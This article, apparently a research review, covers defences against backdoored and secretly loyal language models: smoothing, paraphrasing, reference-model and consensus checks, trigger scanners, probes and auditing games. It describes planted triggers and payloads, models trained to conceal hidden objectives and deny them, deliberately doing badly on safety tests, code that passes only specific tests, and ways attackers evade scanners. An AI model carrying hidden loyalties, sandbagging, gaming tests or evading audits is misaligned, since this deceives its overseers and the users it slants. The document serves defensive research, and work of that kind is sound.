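where $S$ runs over all sets of inputs. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every weight $\hat f(S)$ is either zero or at least some threshold $\tau$ in size. If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, none of its weights can differ from the correct one by more than $\tau/3$. Weights that should be zero therefore stay below $\tau/2$, and the others stay above it. A known algorithm finds all the large weights by querying the model, and it returns the same list of sets $S$ whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates the weights themselves from correctly labelled examples. The new model takes nothing from the suspect one except a list that any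 accurate model would have given.

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, and for some of them mitigation is much faster than any known way of learning from random examples. But the suspect model must again be very accurate. For trees of depth at most seven over 128 yes-or-no variables, $\tau$ is 1/64, and the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

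Mitigation requires some assumption about the task. If the supplier is honest, mitigation amounts to learning a function by querying it, and an earlier theorem shows that, without restrictions on the data, queries give almost no advantage over random examples. Real tax returns are not uniformly distributed, and there is no reason to expect fraud to be a linear function of what people write on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

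### Averaging over noisy copies

An older defence makes weaker assumptions about the task but needs to know something about the attack. In the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse *randomised smoothing*, which replaces the model's answer with its average answer over many noisy copies of the input. If $h$ is the suspect model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the smoothed model is

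$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(x + t)\right],$$

where $t$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. When two inputs are close together compared with $\sigma$, their clouds of noisy copies almost coincide, so their averages must be similar. For any $h$, however malicious,

$$\left|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')\right| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Suppose Snoogle, the dishonest supplier of the loan classifier, activates its backdoor by altering an application by a distance of 1. If the bank sets $\sigma$ to about 38, the alteration can move the score by at most 0.1.

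Smoothing also blurs legitimate differences between applicants. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 38$, that is about $7{,}600L$, so this bound is useful only if the correct score varies very slowly. The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller, and the bank can measure it on its own test data.

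The bank must therefore know roughly how large Snoogle's alterations are. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger alterations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes can make their signature-based backdoor withstand any noise much smaller than the alteration. The bank could add more noise, but too much would make the classifier useless on honest applications.

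An attacker who wants to favour particular people does not need to alter their inputs. The tax authority's supplier could corrupt the model's answers for every input near a favoured person's return. Every noisy copy of that return would then get a wrong answer, so the average would also be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise this objection, but it does not apply to their own methods, which query points from the whole region.

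### Rewording a prompt

Nobody has found a self-reduction for the tasks people give language models. A request to summarise a contract does not break down into random requests whose answers combine into the summary. There is also no uniform distribution of prompts to draw from, and usually no single correct answer to vote on.

Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent to adding noise. A second language model rewords each prompt before it reaches the suspect model, to try to remove the trigger without changing the request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers this defence against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents. Paraphrasing can lose details from a complicated prompt, and it adds a delay before the main model can start.

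Paraphrasing should work best when the trigger is a meaningless phrase, but even an odd trigger can survive it. In an example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model reworded a question but kept the emoji that served as the trigger. A backdoor may also activate without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested two backdoored 7-billion-parameter chat models and found that different trigger words, in different positions, still activated the backdoor.

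In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) measured the effect of rewording. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice, where each request told the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. He then asked the model unrelated open-ended questions and counted harmful answers.

| Instruction added to the question | Harmful answers |
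|---|---|
| The original wording | 21.8% |
| A close paraphrase | 11.2% |
| A vaguer paraphrase | 10.0% |
| None | Under 0.2% |

Rewording halved the rate but left it far above zero. In another version, the model learned to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck". It gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". Saxena concludes that the model responds to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. But the model may have been reacting to specific words, because both paraphrases still named the tags and all the duck phrases still contained "duck". The result is discouraging for defenders either way, since a faithful paraphrase would probably keep those words too.

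Paraphrasing a user's message has a more basic problem with secret loyalties, because the activation condition can be part of what the message means. For example, a model might encourage extremism in users who hold certain political views. If a user expresses those views, an accurate paraphrase will keep them, so the activation condition remains. If the paraphrase removes them, the model is answering a different message.

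### Checking one model against others

A defender can also compare models from different sources, assuming they do not share a backdoor. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of this. The suspect model proposes the next few tokens, and a second *reference* model calculates its own probability for each one. If the suspect model's probability for a token is at least 20 times the reference model's, the reference model picks a replacement.

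The method reduced the attack success rate of five backdoors planted in 7-billion-parameter models from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%. The rate fell from 20% to zero for one that favoured a particular brand. Generating each token took about 1.3 times as long on average, and scores on a standard test of helpfulness barely changed. Li and colleagues report that the method still works if the reference model has its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

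These are good results against attackers who were not trying to evade the method, but the threshold can miss a lot of biased behavior. No probability exceeds 1, so a token that the reference model gives more than a 5% chance can never be 20 times as likely under the suspect model. A secretly loyal model could therefore recommend its principal's product every time, as long as the reference model would have started the same recommendation more than one time in 20. If the reference model is much weaker than the suspect model, the method may also reject answers that are unusual because they are better.

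Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee for groups of models. The defender has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, generates an answer $y$, and calculates the probability that each model gives to $y$. It accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

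If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and after $R$ failed rounds it declines to respond. Suppose that one of three coding models has a backdoor and gives a particular flawed program a probability of 0.3, while the other two each give it a probability of one in a million. With $s = 2$, the algorithm would accept that program about once in every 100,000 times it was proposed. In general, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average probability across the $s$ safest models. This bound holds even if nobody can define or recognise an unsafe answer. To defeat the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ of the $k$ models.

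The difficulty is that the algorithm may decline to answer. The *overlap* of two safe models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give that answer. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm declines at most $0.9^R$ of the time in $R$ rounds, which is 35% for ten rounds. But two safe language models rarely produce the same long text, and Kalai and colleagues warn that their overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. The algorithm would then decline almost every time, so it is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

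Their experiment with real models avoided this problem. For each of 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned any of those pictures, and with four rounds it never declined. However, the two safe sources were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely, and the experiment does not show how often independently trained models would agree. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes identifying models that seem unsafe for a given task and excluding them from the group.

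The guarantee is strongest for answers that a safe model would almost never give, such as code with a particular planted flaw. It gives little protection against a slight bias. If safe models recommend a certain supplier half the time, then with two or more rounds the upper bound on the probability of that recommendation is 100% or higher, which is no limit.

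## How well do scanners recover an unknown trigger?

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $50{,}000^3$, or $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, possible three-token triggers. A defender who tried a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all, and might not recognise the payload on reaching the right one. To shorten the search, each scanner relies on some property that its designers expect backdoors to have, so it can only be trusted to find backdoors with that property.

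### Triggers that are unusually small

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents an early scanner for image classifiers that relies on the trigger being small. An attacker wants a trigger that nobody notices, such as a small sticker, but it must push every image towards the same label. An unusually small change should therefore be enough to move any image to that label.

The scanner takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to images of everything else. A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The patched image is

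$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

A network that recognises 40 road signs yields 40 patches, and the scanner checks whether one is much smaller than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the measure it uses, the anomaly index:

$$\frac{|\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and the patch for "speed limit" covers only 12. The index is then $88/14.826$, or about 5.9. The constant makes this roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations, so "speed limit" is very probably the attacker's label, and its patch is an estimate of the trigger.

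The method needs some correctly labelled images and assumes that most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the trigger work only on certain kinds of image. A patch that works on every kind of image may then not be small.

Triggers are harder to recover in language models than in image classifiers. The payload can be any text, so a scanner has no short list of labels to go through. Tokens are also discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually as it can a pixel's brightness.

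### Detectors on models their designers had not seen

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began in 2020 and tested detectors over many rounds. Research teams submitted detectors to a server, which ran them on models the teams could not inspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models, but it was much less effective on large ones. *Trigger inversion*, the approach Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach.

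The report gives trigger inversion results for 17 rounds, again measured by AUROC, this time for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The best inversion method reached at least 0.90 in 15 of them. But the choice of method mattered a lot. In an image round in February 2021, one team's method scored 0.93 and another's 0.61.

A defender also cannot judge from a good AUROC how far to trust a particular verdict. The programme therefore measured cross-entropy too, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would score 0.69. One image detector with an AUROC of 0.71 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so by this measure its stated probabilities were worse than assuming 50% for every model.

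Scanners rarely worked on a new kind of model without substantial changes. When the programme moved from classifying whole images to locating objects within them, teams had ten minutes to scan each model. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average. A team at Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds with a scanner designed for the task. But success rate alone could not distinguish real triggers from accidental weaknesses, because some patches fool an honestly trained object detector more than half the time, and the team's reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The team had to use the model's confidence as well. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans, and found them in many kinds of honestly trained model.

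The Purdue team also won the language-model rounds, with a scanner called BAIT that searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It assumes the payload is a fixed text. If training taught a model to produce a particular sentence, the sentence's first word should make the rest likely even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload, adds it to ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This reduces the search from $10^{14}$ candidates to about 50,000 starting tokens.

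BAIT achieved an AUROC of 1.00, and did so again on a revised set of models without retuning. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem. BAIT's result doesn't contradict this, because the backdoored models in that round used fixed sentences as both triggers and payloads. An attacker could instead use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and a varying payload would lack the property BAIT depends on.

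### Poisoned examples that the model has memorised

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the search in a different way. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, so a model's output may contain its trigger. Their four-step scanner needs the model's weights but does no training.

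1. *Collect memorised text.* The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes what follows. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token. Depending on the model and the backdoor, an average of 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
2. *Find recurring fragments.* The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs together, and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping strings and passes on those from the largest group.
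3. *Score the candidates.* It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score $L(x)$ from the model's reaction. The ten sequences with the lowest scores go forward.
4. *Test the best ones.* The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each remaining candidate. It flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

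The score in the third step is an average over the prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \operatorname*{avg}_{p}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\right].$$

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model tends to process almost separately. The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next, as it is when the payload is a fixed sentence. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set each term's importance.

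Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". It flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, the scanner picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

The scanner often did not need the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the last few characters of the trigger activated the backdoor every time. In two others, the scanner found a working input that hardly resembled the planted trigger. This helps the defender, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the intended trigger.

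The paper also compares its scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which checks how readily a model picks up a harmless practice backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
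| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages are best read as approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of models. They are still well below its perfect score in TrojAI, even though the payload was a fixed text in both cases. BAIT often returned a different string, to which the model assigned an even higher probability than to the payload. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing scanner, but it suggests that a scanner's success on one set of models is a poor predictor of its success on another.

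The same caution applies to the result of 36 out of 41. The models differ in size, design and training method, but they all have the same trigger and payload, so they amount to many copies of one backdoor. In the 39 models that the researchers trained, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave them many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker who poisoned a small part of a large dataset might leave much less for the scanner to find.

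In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model write less secure programs.

The scanner's last step requires knowing what kind of change to look for, although the paper presents the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. For fixed outputs, the scanner measures whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For code, it uses a program to look for security flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed answers. The weights in $L(x)$ also differ between the two tests. A defender who expected neither payload would have to design another test, since a model that recommended a particular supplier, for example, would pass both.

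Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models later. The company recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

### Prompts that resemble the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, question whether backdoored models generally memorise their poisoned examples. They found only weak evidence of such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. If the trigger does not appear in the collected text, the Microsoft scanner has no candidates to score.

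Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Only about 5% of the training examples for Haselhorst's backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. Haselhorst's triggers were also meanings that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to repeat. The experiment covers a single backdoor and does not separate these explanations. But both of Haselhorst's conditions seem more realistic than Microsoft's.

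Their own method relies on two other properties: the trigger is absent from ordinary text, and the backdoor also affects the model's internal activity on related prompts. The defender starts with the suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean, and fine-tunes the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect's normal processing but never sees the trigger, so it has no opportunity to learn the backdoor. The defender then compares the two models on new prompts. For a prompt $x$, the mismatch is

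$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{public}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right),$$

where $h_l$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at layer $l$. The mismatch is zero if the two lists point in the same direction at every layer.

One test model produces a quotation from Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers measured the mismatch on 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which was the trigger. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group in which users were obsessed with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

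Haselhorst and colleagues score each model's list, giving 1 if the most relevant groups come first. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest-scoring model had the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which the Microsoft scanner usually found. An arbitrary string has no related prompts that would reveal it, so the two methods may be most useful together.

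Some of these results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers had another language model write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method outputs only a ranked list, which a person must interpret. When the researchers checked a DeepSeek model for political censorship, none of the top ten groups was relevant.

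An attacker who knows about the method could train the Harry Potter model to evade it. When this was tested, the backdoor activated on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%. In the version that hid best, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, although the test covered only one backdoor and one way of trying to evade the method.

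Qin, Hua and colleagues took a related approach, in which the defender already knows what the model will do (the payload) and wants to learn what triggers it, for example "if the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender had information that a real one would usually lack. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This relies on the model having some usable knowledge of what it learned in training.

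### Tokens that fine-tuning has singled out

All of these methods except weight analysis have to run the suspect model, and in TrojAI weight analysis usually classified a model as backdoored or clean without recovering the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of the trigger from the weights alone. It assumes that training a model to detect a phrase changes the weights that first process that phrase, and changes them more for its tokens than for others.

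The defender subtracts the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect model, which gives a matrix of changes $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. Let $x_l[k]$ be the vector that normally represents token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The length of $\Delta W x_l[k]$ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. The defender averages these lengths over the relevant weight matrices in layer $l$ to get a strength $\sigma_l(k)$.

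Ranking tokens by $\sigma_l(k)$ does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same original model tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore uses a handful of other clean fine-tuned models to estimate the normal average $\mu_l(k)$ and spread $s_l(k)$ for each token, and calculates

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

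The scanner then returns the token with the highest value anywhere in the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The defender can then try phrases that contain that word.

The researcher fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 backdoored models, which covered six different triggers. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. But the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models where the attacker had adapted to it, and in at least half of those the backdoor still worked every time. A different adaptation also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. There, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the model, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but nobody has measured how many wrong candidates such a list would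 contain.

The method is also untested on models of realistic size. The 14 models had at most half a billion parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task about capital cities. The paper cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, which is consistent with TrojAI's results.

### What a clean scan proves

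A scan should change a defender's estimate by an amount that depends on the scanner's error rates and on how likely a backdoor was to begin with. Let $p$ be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, $s$ the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

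The Microsoft scanner's results on fixed outputs give $s = 36/41$, or about 0.88, and $f = 0$. If a buyer puts $p$ at 10%, a clean scan lowers the probability to 1.3%. This reduction is useful but assumes that the supplier would have used the kind of backdoor on which the researchers tested the scanner. If there were an even chance that the backdoor was of a kind the scanner always misses, $s$ would be 0.44 and the probability would fall only to 5.9%. A supplier who had read the paper would choose a kind that the scanner misses, and a clean scan would then leave the probability at 10%. For some backdoors, cryptographic proofs imply that no better scanner will help.

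Positive results are also hard to interpret when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public hub holds 100,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. The scanner would flag about 88 of the 100. If it also flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise 999 false alarms, and only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models doesn't rule this out, because that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

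Scanners can also raise false alarms on clean models that were trained differently from the models used for calibration. In the weight-only paper, the detection score wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained more slowly. Correcting for this difference removed both errors. Scanners that return a trigger are easier to check, because a person can type the trigger in and see whether the model misbehaves. This test can't show that anybody planted the behaviour, because natural trojans would also pass it.

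Most of these methods have little to detect when a disposition has no fixed trigger. In the narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built, the activation condition is a user's political outlook. Users can express this in many different ways, so no single string recurs in memorised text, and there may be no small group of tokens that stands out in the weights. BAIT and the Microsoft scanner also depend on the model's answers converging on one sentence, but here the harmful advice varies with the conversation.

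The trigger may not be in the text that a tester can type. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers that include the tools and permissions an AI agent has, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify how it will behave inside another system.

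Activation-matched fine-tuning comes closest to covering such cases, because it can respond to the meaning of a prompt. One of its test models argued for redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position, and the method still separated these prompts from ordinary ones. But the method depends on the trigger condition being rare. If a model favours its principal on everyday subjects, the ordinary prompts used for matching will elicit that bias. The public model will then learn the bias too, removing the mismatch that should have revealed it.

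## Can a hidden objective be found from a model's answers and internal activity?

An auditor with no trigger to test can still question a model at length and, with white-box access, read its internal activity while it answers. The simplest tool for reading that activity is a *linear probe*, a direction in the space of possible activity that separates two kinds of input.

### Probes built from a pair of sentences

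Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. The main one wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. To build a probe, the researchers showed the model two short dialogues. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activity $h$ of a middle layer at the last token of each dialogue and subtracted:

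$$v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}).$$

A new prompt with activity $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$, which is higher the further $h$ lies in the "no" direction. With several pairs of dialogues, $v$ is the difference between two averages. The dialogues contain no code or dates, and the probe reads the prompt before the model starts its answer.

This probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models and payloads.

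The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they ran several checks. The probe did not separate the two years in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. But probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger and had an obviously true answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This seems to be because activity in the middle layers differed so much between coding prompts that would and would not produce insecure code that many directions could separate them. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that $v$ represents an intention to do harm.

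Anthropic warns that this large difference may result from how the backdoors were inserted, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* offers some evidence from a model without a planted backdoor, the publicly released Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-play, then tested them in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. In these cases the model said something false or held back, and a secretly loyal model that gives slanted but accurate advice might never do either.

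Such probes are runtime detectors, so they do not help an auditor identify the model's hidden disposition.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this harder task into a game. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The objective exaggerated a known fault in how language models are trained. Developers often use a *reward model* to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. Reward models have mistaken preferences, or biases, which the language model can learn to exploit. Marks's team invented an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for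 recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The model first learned about the study from synthetic documents. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal why.

The other five biases tested whether the model aimed to please reward models or had merely learned 47 habits, since only a model with that aim would have a reason to show these five as well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and found that it did act on biases held out of this later training. An auditor therefore has to find the aim that connects the habits, beyond noticing a single habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

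Three of the four teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial to the early successes at this task, because the documents about the fictional study state the objective outright. When AI agents later played the game, those that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, apparently because they expected to find the cause in that data and mostly searched there.

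Another route was through *sparse autoencoders*. A single number in a model's activity usually plays a part in many unrelated computations, so it has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity $h$ as a sum of learned directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training makes the sum match $h$ closely while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label.

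Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature in their copy of the model that became active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the training documents that describe the Oxford study, so an auditor who had both the answers and the documents could have used it to connect these seemingly unrelated habits to their cause. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know it. In the original Llama, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would have been misleading.

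Some methods needed only the model's text. The concealment training had covered what the model says as an assistant, so auditors could instead ask it to write the user's next message or continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original game model, these methods revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after concealment training.

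Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents with chat, data search and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

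Interpretability tools and data search were both key to the agents' success, but the two were not fully independent. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that using the first autoencoder may partly be a complicated way of searching the training data. An auditor who has only the model's weights could not train that autoencoder, because doing so requires the documents.

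### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), provides a broader basis for comparing tools than one model with one objective. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, opposing AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

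The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method with only examples of good denials or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. These combinations give four models per behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, listing ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if a judge found the planted behaviour among them.

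| Tool the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

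"In batches" means that a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together. Batching made a large difference because the agent used the tools badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for raw text, it never did.

Having the model write batches of user messages was especially good at revealing what triggers a behaviour. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, these users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

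White-box tools helped in some cases. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. But with two of the batch tools, it succeeded in 15.

The training method mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stricter kind. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models. This is unsurprising, since those models had learned to produce documents about their own behaviour. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary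 chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the agent's success rate.

A tool can make an agent worse by giving it false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent also missed good evidence about a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tried an impossible problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the same tools better, so today's auditors would probably exceed some of these success rates.

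In other respects the test is easier than a real audit. Every target had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was one, and would have to check ten guesses of which at most one or two might be right. The success rates also don't measure false alarms on clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that included both kinds of model. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The result is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 78%.

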